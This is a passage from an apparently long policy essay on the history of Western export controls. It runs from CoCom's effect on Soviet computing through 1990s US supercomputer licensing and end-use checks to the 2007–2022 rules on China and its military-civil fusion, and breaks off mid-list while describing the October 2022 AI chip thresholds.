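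The CIA used a clearer method. Its analysts compared the dates on which American and Soviet factories first delivered civilian products that did the same job. This overstates the progress of a country that can make a new product only in small numbers. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or about 60,000 to 600,000. They thought the American lead would be several years longer if they counted volume and quality. The date of first delivery is therefore a poor measure for a whole economy, though it may be a fair one for a missile program that needs a few hundred chips.

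In 1985 the CIA and the Pentagon roughly agreed on how far ahead American chips were, but stressed opposite trends. The Pentagon, which was arguing for better protection of Western technology, emphasized how much the lead had shrunk. The CIA expected the lead to grow by one to three years by 1986 in all the main computer technologies. In 1987 the National Academies panel saw no sign that the Soviet Union was catching up and thought the gap might be widening.

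A lead in technology also differs from a lead in weapons. CNN Money (1985) reported that the Soviet Union was catching up in six of the 20 technologies the Pentagon considered most important militarily. That comparison covered technology that was ready to use, whether or not it was in a weapon yet. The National Academies panel found that some deployed Soviet equipment was as modern as the West's, partly because the United States took so long to buy its own.

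### The case that controls caused the lag

To blame the lag on CoCom, one has to show that Soviet industry needed Western technology, that the controls kept much of it out, and that Soviet factories would have used it well.

The Soviet Union needed foreign computing technology. The CIA judged that the Soviets had modeled many, and probably most, of their microprocessors on American products. Its analysts expected further Soviet progress to depend heavily on foreign hardware and software.

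There is also good evidence that CoCom's restrictions held back Soviet computing. Soviet designers often built a processor from several chips when Western companies would have used one, which the CIA attributed to weak chipmaking. CoCom restricted much of the equipment that could have helped. The Office of the Secretary of Defense attributed most of the Soviet chip industry's advances to equipment that Soviet buyers obtained despite the controls. If getting these machines closed the gap by several years, going without them must have held the industry back. The evidence that CoCom leaked is therefore also some of the best evidence that it controlled the right goods.

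Soviet factories and offices might not have used more technology well even if they had been able to get it. Software is a useful test because CoCom could do little to keep it out. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, points out that Soviet-bloc countries had legally bought some IBM computers with the software included. The Soviet Union still lagged by five to ten years in large software systems. This was partly because many Soviet computers had too little memory to run modern programs, but Goodman also blames the lack of companies that helped customers use their machines.

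The Soviet Union had also fallen behind partly by choice. In 1951 it built an electronic computer close to the best in the world, and in 1953 it became the third country to put one into regular production. But its leaders at the time saw little need for many general-purpose computers. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistorized successor, the M-220, in about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Knowledge of transistors had spread widely by then, and Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had better computers sooner if it had pressed for them.

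### What Soviet industry did with the technology it got

Lind and Mastanduno put more blame on Soviet inefficiency than on CoCom because Soviet buyers obtained much of the technology they wanted but could not spread it through industry or improve on it.

A factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, produced little even though no export control was stopping it from working. A Japanese company built it to make a type of computer memory and handed it over ready to run in December 1976. It could produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of capacity. New factories often start slowly, but the CIA traced the shortfall to poor Soviet metals, not to the Japanese equipment.

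At an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan, a computer ran for three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen, in a room without air conditioning. Goodman explains that manufacturers had little reason to help such customers. Planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many central processors it made, so printers, disk drives and repairs came second. Planners also chose the factory's customers, who could not switch suppliers. A manager who tried a new product risked missing that year's quota, and one who did very well could expect a higher quota the next year.

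The economist Philip Hanson found similar problems in the chemical industry, where Western equipment left Soviet plants dependent on more Western equipment. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts one case in which Soviet managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and turning three times counterclockwise.

This explanation works less well for weapons. The army had first claim on good engineers and scarce parts, and the CIA thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military projects. The shortages fell on other users and on Soviet allies. Designers also worked around unreliable parts by putting three computers on each intercontinental missile. Individual computers failed in test flights, but the CIA knew of no test that failed as a result.

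The Soviet military was held back most where it needed very fast computing. The first commercial American supercomputer, the Cray-1, was delivered in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985. Its analysts were reasonably confident that this lag had delayed, weakened or ruled out some military systems, such as missile defense and command networks that had to process large amounts of data in real time. They found the effect on other weapons much harder to judge, because Soviet designers may have kept their plans modest to suit the computers they had.

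### Whether copying locked in the lag

The historian Chris Miller argues that copying ensured that the Soviet chip industry would stay behind, because Western companies had moved on by the time Soviet engineers could reproduce a product. Soviet mainframes fit this pattern. The first Ryad computers, which followed the IBM 360, arrived seven to eight years after the originals, and the second generation, based on the IBM 370, was just as late. A country that takes seven years to copy each computer will stay seven years behind, even if it gets every new model on the day of release.

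The Office of the Secretary of Defense warned that chips were becoming so complex that engineers copying them would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master the production process as well. Copying would therefore take longer with each generation, even with more smuggled samples.

But copying did not always fail. Goodman notes that several companies outside the Soviet bloc also adopted IBM's basic design, Japanese firms most successfully. The Soviet-designed alternative, the Ural-10 series of compatible computers, was not promising either. It was hard to program, and factories probably made no more than 1,000 machines, while IBM had built more than 35,000 of the 360 series by 1970.

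Copying can explain why the lag persisted, but not why each copy took so long. Controls probably contributed to the delays by making it harder for Western companies to supply production equipment and teach Soviet engineers to use it. The Soviet government made the delays worse by restricting its citizens' travel and the sharing of information, so engineers often repeated work others had already done.

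### What would settle the argument

The effect of the controls can only be estimated, because nobody can observe a Soviet Union that traded freely with the West. Defense Department studies tried to work out how much money the Soviet military would have saved without the controls. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reports that the low end of their range was $500 million. But a dollar figure does not show how many years earlier the Soviet military would have had a given weapon.

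The Soviet Union announced a 200-megabyte disk drive about ten years after IBM and about four years after Bulgaria had begun making a similar one in small numbers. CoCom restricted sales to both countries, so its controls cannot easily explain why the Soviet Union was four years behind Bulgaria. The comparison is imperfect, because the Soviet bloc had assigned Bulgaria to specialize in disks, and Soviet planners may have been content to wait.

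The timing also does not show clearly whether the controls mattered. The West's lead in microelectronics shrank during the 1970s, when trade was freer and diversion was widespread, and analysts expected it to grow in the 1980s, after the controls tightened. This pattern is consistent with the controls having an effect, but chips were also becoming harder to copy in the 1980s, which would have widened the gap anyway. The end of CoCom does not settle the question either, because the Soviet economy had already collapsed.

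Factory records could separate the explanations better. If Soviet military plants got as many good chips from a Western machine as Western plants did, the main limit would have been the number of machines, which CoCom could affect. If they got far fewer, the main problem would have been the factories. Comparing military plants with civilian ones would show whether high priority could overcome the weaknesses of central planning.

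Verdicts on CoCom differ less than they appear to. Hanson concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", but later suggest its results were mixed. Even Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls plausibly helped preserve the Western lead.

The evidence best supports the view that CoCom succeeded only in a narrow range of technologies. The National Academies panel thought that most of the benefit came from a few products, such as very fast computers, extremely precise test instruments and equipment for making dense chips. The controls probably delayed the Soviet Union by some years in these areas. They probably had much less effect on ordinary computers, which Soviet industry could build after a delay and Soviet offices often used badly.

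### Why China is a different case

Chinese companies are much better at using foreign technology than Soviet enterprises were. China built its solar industry with Australian expertise and Californian capital, while the government created demand at home. By 2025, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, China accounted for about 80 percent of the world's exports of solar cells and a similar share of its lithium-ion batteries. After losing access to the best lithography machines, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, used older ones to make fairly advanced chips, although a smaller share of its chips worked than at leading foreign factories.

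Competition abroad is one reason for the difference. Chinese companies that sell abroad can lose customers to rivals, a pressure that Soviet computer factories lacked. Galeev and Sastry write that Soviet computers rarely crossed even the borders of the Eastern bloc. This is probably an overstatement, since Goodman describes Soviet exports to several allies, but those buyers had few alternatives. China can also recruit people who know the technology. Its companies have hired specialists from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, whereas the Soviet Union attracted very few such people.

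Greater skill in using foreign technology increases both the gain that controls deny a country and the value of whatever gets through, so it does not by itself make controls less useful against China. Let a be the share a country obtains of the foreign technology it wants, and u the value it gets from that technology as a fraction of what a leading Western company would get. Its gain is then roughly a × u. Suppose controls cut a from 1 to 0.5. If u is 0.2, as it might be in a badly run economy, the gain falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If u is 0.8, the gain falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so the same controls deny four times as much, but every item that gets through is also worth four times as much.

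This calculation leaves out China's other advantage, its domestic substitutes. Lind and Mastanduno argue that scarcity may even speed up Chinese innovation by forcing companies to improve their own products. The CIA noted that American chipmakers owed much of their progress to mass production, which quickly exposed faults in their methods. A ban could help Chinese chipmakers in the same way, because it gives them more customers and so more experience with mass production. But the ban would still slow them down if they could not get the machines they needed to expand.

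Some Soviet problems have parallels in China. Galeev and Sastry liken the bidding wars between Soviet agencies to the inefficient stockpiling of AI chips by Chinese companies and local governments. Beijing is trying to coordinate its provinces better, so this weakness may not last.

CoCom's most transferable lesson is probably that export controls can delay a rival. In *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a Texas National Security Review interview with both scholars, Mastanduno says that controls can make "a modest contribution" at best to staying ahead. Lind adds that their value depends on what the United States does with the time gained. Controls will also do more economic harm to the countries imposing them than they did in the Cold War. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10 percent of CoCom members' total, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany,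 Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals.

CoCom's experience with civil sales is a less reliable guide for China. The Soviet state had great power over its factories, but its civil and military industries were not closely linked, and little technology passed between them. A computer left idle in an Uzbek institute was of little use to the army. The Chinese state also has power over companies, but its army wants to draw on the civil technology industry. An AI chip sold to a large Chinese internet company would go to one of the country's most capable users, so its potential military value is probably greater than CoCom's record with civil computers suggests.

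## 1992 to 2006: supercomputers and end-use checks in Russia and China

When CoCom disbanded in March 1994, the United States lost its veto over its allies' sales. This mattered for five-axis machine tools, which cut metal in five directions at once and can make strong, light aircraft parts. GAO's *Export Controls* (1996) reports that the former members still controlled these tools but no longer had to notify one another before a sale.

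The Wassenaar Arrangement kept this looser approach, and its members, 33 by 1998, exchanged information about their exports. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) had predicted that they would struggle to agree on which technologies to control and why. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, thought the United States might have to choose between losing trade through strict unilateral controls and weakening its security through lax ones.

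American policy toward China in the 1990s, as Kot describes it, already depended on telling civil uses from military ones.

### Limits by country and speed

In January 1996 the Clinton administration tied its computer controls to the buyer's country, the kind of buyer and the speed of the machine. Officials measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, a figure for raw power that may not match a computer's performance on a particular job. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes four tiers:

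| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | Never |
| 2 | Parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | Countries of military or proliferation concern, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civil users, above 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | States such as Iran and North Korea | Sales essentially prohibited |

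Exporters had to decide for themselves whether a buyer in tier 3 was civil or military. Gary Milhollin, a campaigner against nuclear proliferation, called this arrangement a "dishonor system". Licenses for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and almost 96 percent of exports needed no license. Some industry and government officials concluded that companies lacked the information to tell civil buyers from military ones, especially in China. Companies also had a reason to believe a buyer that claimed to be civil, since classing it as military meant delay and perhaps a lost sale.

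The administration relied heavily on a Stanford University study, which concluded that by 1997 computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be too widespread to control. GAO found no empirical evidence or analysis behind this conclusion. American companies dominated sales abroad, and their few competitors, in Japan and Europe, faced similar export controls. An Energy Department official told GAO that Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS. So the machines the new rules decontrolled were still hard for tier 3 countries to get elsewhere.

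But even a well-chosen limit soon went out of date. In July 1999 the administration raised the civil limit in tier 3 to 12,300 MTOPS and announced that the military limit would rise to 6,500, more than three times the old one. Lewis, in *H200*, an essay on the failures of export controls, writes that buyers could also combine slower chips that needed no license. Johnston cites a 1997 report that China had acquired "hundreds" of computers above the 2,000 limit by upgrading slower ones. In 1998 GAO asked government agencies about illegal upgrades, and they offered no evidence of any. This is weak evidence that there were none in China, which had not yet let American officials inspect its computers.

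### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

In October 1996 it emerged that the administration was considering a license for Hewlett-Packard to sell a powerful computer to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy. Russian officials said they needed such machines to keep their nuclear weapons safe and reliable after the treaty banning nuclear tests. The administration refused this sale and a similar one by IBM.

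In February 1997 the Russian minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had obtained several computers from another American company, Silicon Graphics, without a license. They were for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Mikhailov boasted that they were ten times faster than any previously available in Russia. According to Johnston, the head of Silicon Graphics said that Russian officials had told the company the computers were for "environmental science".

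The computers ran at about 4,500 MTOPS, so they could be sold without a license to a civil buyer but not to a weapons laboratory. Because of the false declaration, the sale never reached an official who might have questioned it. The buyer was easy to identify. It had used the laboratory's formal name, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, which a 1995 Commerce Department handbook listed as a nuclear weapons design facility. The institute's website also described its work on nuclear explosives.

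IBM machines also reached Russia. GAO reports that exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and that an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 violations of export law. Its fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 per violation, was the highest the law allowed.

It is less clear how much Russian weapons designers gained. In a June 1998 study, the Energy Department judged that such computers would help Russia less than some other countries because Russia had so much data from past nuclear tests, though they could make it more confident that its weapons still worked. The department judged that the computers could have the greatest effect on China's nuclear program, particularly under a test ban.

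A computer made by Sun Microsystems also turned up at a Chinese military institute and was returned to the United States in 1997. The return was unusual because American law could not compel it. An unlicensed sale to a Chinese military user was among the cases that led Congress to tighten the rules, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999).

### McDonnell Douglas machine tools

A sale of machine tools to China is a better test of end-use licensing, because the exporter applied for licenses and officials attached strict conditions. In 1994 the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas was closing an Ohio plant that had made parts for bombers and missiles. It sold the equipment to CATIC, a state company that bought for China's military and for much of its civil aviation. The declared use was to make parts for 40 airliners the two companies planned to build in China.

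The factory meant to use the tools did not exist yet. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tools offered more capacity than 40 airliners required, and the press reported that July that China would build only 20. Other defense officials worried that the aircraft industry could use the surplus capacity for military work. It could have done that work with the American tools or with older tools that the American ones freed up. The second case would have been displacement.

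McDonnell Douglas had a strong reason to press ahead with the sale. The tools were worth about $5 million, but CATIC had written that the purchase would have "a big influence" on the airliner program, which was reportedly worth about $1 billion.

Officials agreed to the sale on condition that CATIC keep all the tools in one place until the factory was ready and use them only for the airliners and related work. McDonnell Douglas had to inspect them every quarter, and meters would record how long they ran. CATIC also had to promise in writing that it would put the tools to civil use. When the American embassy obtained this promise, it reported that CATIC had not decided where to build the factory. The Commerce Department issued the licenses the next day.

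McDonnell Douglas took an inventory on March 24, 1995, as the licenses required, and then reported that six tools had gone to the Nanchang Aircraft Company. Nanchang made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles for the army, as well as motorcycles. One of the six, a press for shaping sheet metal, was partly installed in a new building designed for it.

Six weeks later Commerce suspended the licenses for four tools that had not yet shipped. McDonnell Douglas asked to leave the six tools at Nanchang to make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles, but Commerce insisted on moving them. It later approved a factory in Shanghai that was to assemble the airliners. The press arrived there in August 1996, more than 16 months after the inventory. The Shanghai factory already had two presses and did not plan to use this one.

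Punishment was even slower. Commerce's enforcement office waited six months to open an investigation. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Firms Diverted U.S. Machine Tools, Commerce Department Finds* reports that Commerce concluded three Chinese companies had "knowingly violated" the rules. The office's headquarters still rejected a proposal from its Los Angeles branch to cut CATIC off temporarily from all American exports. A four-year investigation led to a criminal indictment of McDonnell Douglas and CATIC on 16 counts, according to FreightWaves' *DOJ Indicts McDonnell Douglas, CATIC for Illegal Exports to China*.

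American officials thought the conditions had worked, and GAO agrees that the tools left Nanchang before anybody could misuse them. The inventory revealed the diversion within months, and CATIC's promise gave Washington grounds for demanding the move. But if the press had been running in March 1995, Nanchang could have used it for more than a year. China also objected to visits by embassy staff, so Washington depended on the seller's account of what was happening there.

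The conditions would have done less to prevent shared use. During the review, one official noted that the company's staff could tell if a tool was making parts for something other than the airliners, but not whether those parts were military. Others pointed out that a meter would show how long a tool had run but not what it had made.

### The law that required checks

Congress responded to the computer sales in the defense act for fiscal year 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997. Exporters now had to notify Commerce before selling a computer of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to a civil buyer in tier 3. Five agencies had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a license.

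GAO counted 938 notices between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies let 828 sales go ahead and objected to 101. Of those 101, they later approved 16, refused 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked those sales. Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had already received such computers without a license. The arms control agency alone objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecommunications organizations, because it believed they had close ties to the military.

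The law also told Commerce to inspect every computer above 2,000 MTOPS that Americans sold to a tier 3 country. These are the results for the first year:

| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 190 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 40 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| India | 29 | 20 | 9 |
| Others | 55 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 286 |

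China rejected checks on grounds of sovereignty until June 1998, when its trade ministry reached a legally non-binding arrangement with Commerce. It still refused checks on the 105 computers shipped before that date. Another 82 did not qualify for checks because they had arrived without an end-user certificate from the Chinese government, an early form of today's end-user statement. American rules did not require exporters to obtain this certificate until 1999. Requests to inspect the remaining three were pending.

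Commerce told Congress that all 104 completed checks were favorable. But in another check, which it classed as incomplete, officials had found that a distributor had sold two computers to a military user, so the perfect record depended partly on which checks Commerce counted. The case is also evidence that visits could catch diversion when officials managed to make them.

### What inspectors did on their visits

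GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) covered all dual-use goods. In fiscal years 2000 to 2002, Commerce approved 7,680 licenses for countries of concern, 2,644 of them for China, and completed 428 end-use checks. Officials rated 82 percent of the checks favorable, but in 62 of the favorable cases no inspector had seen the item. In Russia, for example, inspectors accepted a company's word about thermal cameras that its staff had taken on sales trips.

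Almost all the licenses carried conditions, but inspectors often did not ask about them. Of 25 companies that GAO visited or spoke to, nine said that American officials had not discussed the conditions or tried to verify compliance, and only five had a copy of the conditions. More than three-quarters of the inspectors who answered a survey had no training in electronics, telecommunications and several other technologies involved in 89 percent of the checks.

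Commerce could carry out better checks when it prepared. In February 2003, engineers from Commerce and the Defense Department spent a day studying some chipmaking tools, then examined them in China and confirmed that the company was obeying the license. But unfavorable checks had little effect. After 81 of them worldwide, Commerce put 53 companies on a confidential watch list, but those companies could still get licenses. Officials told GAO that no closed enforcement case had begun with a check.

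Governments differed widely in the access they gave American officials. Russia did not require advance notice, and Hong Kong let them inspect whatever they wanted. India denied access to some sites but became more open in 2003. China required the Commerce Department to follow set procedures and, according to Commerce officials, limited the number of checks each year.

In September 2003 a Chinese official said that a new arrangement, then under negotiation, would allow checks on more kinds of goods. The two governments reached an agreement in 2004, but it is classified. eWeek reports that GAO and Commerce later disagreed about whether any U.S. agreement with China covered on-site reviews under a newer export program. Commerce said it could use the 2004 agreement.

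### How many checks are enough

Commerce had checked only about 6 percent of the licenses, but the number of checks matters more than the percentage. Suppose that a share f of the items is missing, that officials choose which ones to check at random, and that a visit always reveals a missing item. Each check then finds its item in place with probability 1 − f, and n checks all do so with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

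1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of the items are missing, inspectors who check 60 will find at least one missing item about 95 percent of the time, because 0.95^60 is about 0.05. The chance is about the same whether the buyers have 2,000 items or 200,000. If only 1 percent are missing, the chance falls to about 45 percent, and inspectors need about 300 checks to reach 95 percent.

By this standard 428 checks were plenty. If 1 percent of the licensed shipments, or about 77, had gone missing, random checks would have had almost a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. But they would have found only about four of the 77, enough to warn Washington of a problem but not to recover most of the goods. The single check in China in the law's first year had only a 5 percent chance of detecting the loss of 5 percent of shipments.

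Commerce concentrated its checks on the technologies it thought would help weapons programs most, which could find more violations than random checks if its guesses were good. A host government that chooses the time and place can make checks less likely to find violations than random ones, by steering inspectors toward sites where everything is in order. Advance notice may also give a buyer time to correct violations before inspectors arrive.

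Suppose the host can conceal the absence of nine out of ten missing items. A loss of 5 percent then looks to inspectors like a loss of 0.5 percent. Sixty checks have only a 26 percent chance of finding that anything is missing, and raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 600 checks. If the host can conceal every absence, no number of checks will reveal the loss. Careless inspection has a similar effect, since an inspector who approves an item without seeing it will not notice that it is missing.

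### What a visit cannot show

The formula applies only to missing items, so it does not cover shared use, in which the computer stays where it should be. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO in 1998 that it was easy to conceal how a computer was used. Experts could find out by examining its internal data, but this would be expensive and intrusive. The inspectors lacked both training in computers and the skill to recognize a weapons calculation.

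Some licenses allowed closer supervision, including reviews of computer logs, visits at short notice and remote electronic monitoring. These measures resembled the safeguards on large computers sold to the Soviet Union. But Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered supervision the exporter's job. Under their guidelines, inspectors were to find out who had remote access to a computer and for what purpose, but without the logs they had little evidence beyond the buyer's answer.

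## 2007 to 2022: from end-use rules to a country-wide chip ban

Inspectors could check only a few of the goods that Americans sold to China, so the next rule relied more on exporters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007) covered goods that companies could normally sell to China without a license, including some lasers, aircraft engines and navigation systems. From June 2007, an exporter needed a license for these goods if it knew or had reason to know that they were for military use.

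BIS had first proposed 47 entries from its control list. After 57 comments running to more than 1,000 pages, it cut the number to 31, dropping goods of limited military value that China could easily get elsewhere. Some members of the Wassenaar Arrangement said they would not adopt a similar control.

A use was military if the item would go into a weapon or other military product, or help to develop, make or use one. When some commenters asked BIS to publish a list of military buyers, it refused because the control depended on how an item would be used, "not necessarily by whom". So a company like Nanchang, which made motorcycles as well as cruise missiles, could buy these goods for its motorcycles without a license.

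Companies that sold through distributors objected that they often could not know where their products would end up. BIS replied that they already had to screen sales for other forbidden uses. BIS expected the rule to bring in license applications covering about $5 million of goods a year. In the Federal Register (2020), it reported receiving only two or three applications a year for military sales to China, Russia and Venezuela combined. BIS thought exporters did not apply because they expected a refusal. But the count would also have been low if exporters had failed to recognize military uses or preferred not to ask.

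### Trusted buyers

The 2007 rule also let approved Chinese companies, called validated end-users, receive specified goods without a license for each sale. Officials looked for companies that had a record of purely civil work, followed American export rules and would accept on-site reviews. According to *BIS Issues Final Rule on China Exports*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, a committee from several departments had to approve each company unanimously.

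This let officials examine a buyer once, in depth, but a clean record could not show what the buyer would do if the army later asked for help. The basis for the reviews was also uncertain. BIS wrote in 2007 that they were "separate and distinct" from the visits China had agreed to in 2004, but the Commerce Department relied on that agreement in its later dispute with GAO.

The program's best-known Chinese member was AMEC, a leading maker of chipmaking equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that AMEC stayed on the trusted list until December 2024 and that critics saw this as a gap in the controls. It does not accuse AMEC of diverting anything. But by 2024 Washington was trying to slow China's whole chip industry, and a company could weaken that effort without selling to the army.

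### The widening of 2020

In April 2020 BIS extended the end-use rule to military buyers in China. Exporters now needed a license to sell listed goods to the armed forces, national police or intelligence agencies, whatever the goods were for. BIS also added 17 entries to the list, including two groups of information-security products that it had dropped in 2007 after exporters complained. It broadened the definition of military use to include any item that "supports or contributes to" the operation, installation or repair of military equipment. BIS reviewed license applications under a presumption of denial.

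The law firm Covington pointed out in *BIS Tightens Export Controls* (2020) that, under the broader wording, many Chinese organizations might count as military users, depending on how officials interpreted "support". An exporter would then need a license to sell them listed goods, even for civil work.

On the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abolished an exception that had let companies send some controlled goods to most civil buyers in China without a license. In *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020), BIS acknowledged that many countries combine civil and military technology for ordinary economic reasons, but argued that combining them made it harder for exporters to know who would use their goods. It cited cases in which supposedly civil buyers had passed goods to military users, but did not say how many, so outsiders could not judge how common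 the problem was.

The government also issued a list of military end users, something it had declined to do in 2007. The list helps honest exporters, but the army can still buy through an unlisted reseller.

### The Entity List

Officials use the Entity List to name foreign organizations directly. They need "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organization has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Steinfeld writes in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that BIS need not invite public comment before listing a company, and that courts rarely interfere in these decisions.

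These powers are strong, but officials usually need evidence of what an organization has done before they can use them. BIS listed China's National University of Defense Technology in 2015, after the university had used American processors to build two supercomputers that officials believed were helping nuclear weapons work. The American company Cadence still sold chip-design software to the university between 2015 and 2021. The Congressional Research Service reports that Cadence pleaded guilty in 2025 and faced penalties of about $213 million.

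A listing also covers only the organizations it names. BIS listed the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a group of buyers linked to the Chinese government, and reportedly transferred some research teams and chip-design skills to Honor. BIS did not list Honor, which could then buy American technology again. Huawei may have had good commercial reasons to sell, since Honor could not have obtained the same parts while Huawei owned it. But officials can't easily tell whether such a sale really separates the two companies.

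| Control | Who judges the buyer | What they look for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 end-use rule | The exporter | A military use of the item | The exporter may not know |
| Trusted-buyer program | A committee, unanimously | A record of purely civil work | The buyer may change |
| 2020 rule | The exporter, then officials | A military use or a military buyer | A reseller can appear civil |
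| Entity List | A committee, by majority | Evidence of harm or risk | New companies and middlemen are unlisted |

The purpose of the Entity List was changing too. BIS put Huawei on it over dealings with Iran. It added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020 because it was concerned that China was removing the barriers between its civil and defense industries. The strictest licensing policy for SMIC applied only to equipment needed to make the most advanced chips, so officials were already controlling what a company could make as well as whom it supplied.

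### What military-civil fusion asks of companies

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces military-civil fusion to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defense factories to make civil goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, the year of the American end-use rule. Under Xi Jinping, the policy has aimed to give the army access to civil technology and to make defense suppliers compete with civil companies. In 2017 the Communist Party created a commission, headed by Xi, to direct it.

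Many American officials infer that no Chinese company can refuse the army. Two Chinese laws partly support this view. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the government requisition civil property when the country mobilizes. Neither law plainly obliges a company to sell computing time to the army in peacetime. But Kot describes an economy in which the state supervises and directs private capital through formal and informal methods, so a company might comply without receiving a legal order.

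There is also good evidence that China's policy of military-civil fusion falls short of its aims. McFaul and colleagues report that a decade of reforms to open defense contracting has had "mixed success", and that smaller and newer companies still face barriers. The army would have less need for these reforms if it could take what it wanted from private industry. Beijing has used the term "military-civil fusion" less often in recent years, at least in public, although its goals seem unchanged.

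Both views can be true, since a state can have the power to commandeer a company and still be bad at getting useful work from it. But the first view only has to be right occasionally to undermine a license. A promise of civil use is worth little if the government would override it for an important weapons project, even if the army bungles most of its other dealings with private companies.

### Who supplies the army with AI

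The army's purchase notices show how much it relies on companies that sell to it willingly. *Silicon Twist*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined 66,000 purchase records that military units and state-owned defense companies published in 2020. It found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies, and no orders for high-end Chinese alternatives.

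The count of 97 chips is a minimum, because the army keeps many purchases secret. Defense One's *US Chips Are Paving China's Path to AI Superiority* (2022) reported that the chips came through intermediaries and dummy corporations. The army also often bought finished AI systems from universities and private companies, which had bought American chips themselves. A university that builds a system for the army may be a real civil institution with plenty of civil work, so checking that it exists would reveal nothing wrong.

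McFaul and colleagues later assembled a much larger sample of 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. They identified 1,560 winners and examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts more closely. Close to three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of those companies were not under American sanctions. The companies reporting no state ownership won 764 contracts in total, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did.

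The established defense sector was still very important. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or defense-linked research institutions. Most contracts were small. The 2,090 awards with a stated value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The figures exclude classified purchases and include robotics and virtual reality under a broad definition of AI. The researchers relied on what companies said about their ownership, so they probably counted some with hidden state ties as private.

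In all, 3,789 organizations bid for these contracts. With so many bidders, it seems the army can usually find a willing supplier, so the dispute over whether companies can refuse matters less for export controls. The researchers could not tell whether military-civil fusion had caused this interest. Companies may simply have wanted the money, or hoped that a small public contract would lead to larger secret ones.

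Costello (2026), writing for the business-intelligence company WireScreen, looked for middlemen in more than 3,800 military and government purchase records and identified a network of 374 companies and other organizations, including shell companies and commercial intermediaries. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls* cites about 500 instances in these records of military units trying to get such chips. Because a request does not prove a delivery, this figure is better evidence of what the military wanted than of what it received.

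Well-known sales channels can also lead to military customers. *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, published by The Wire China, compared Nvidia's directory of Chinese partners with purchase records. It found that some partners had won contracts from an army unit and from five of the seven universities most closely tied to China's defense industry. Some tenders specified Nvidia chips, but the records did not show that every contract included them.

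The army has since begun buying tools based on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that private companies have won more of this work than state-owned ones. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so a supplier can build a military tool without DeepSeek's help.

These tools expose a weakness in any promise about how a buyer will use its chips. DeepSeek trained a model on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within American limits. If DeepSeek had bought the chips under a license and used them only to train a model for the public, it would have kept its promise, and the army could still have used the model. The Kama River foundry computer had raised the same problem.

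### The thresholds of October 2022

In October 2022 BIS stopped trying to sort buyers of the most advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send such a chip to anyone in China, and most applications faced a presumption of denial. A chip came under the rule if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips.
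- Its processing score was at least 4,800.

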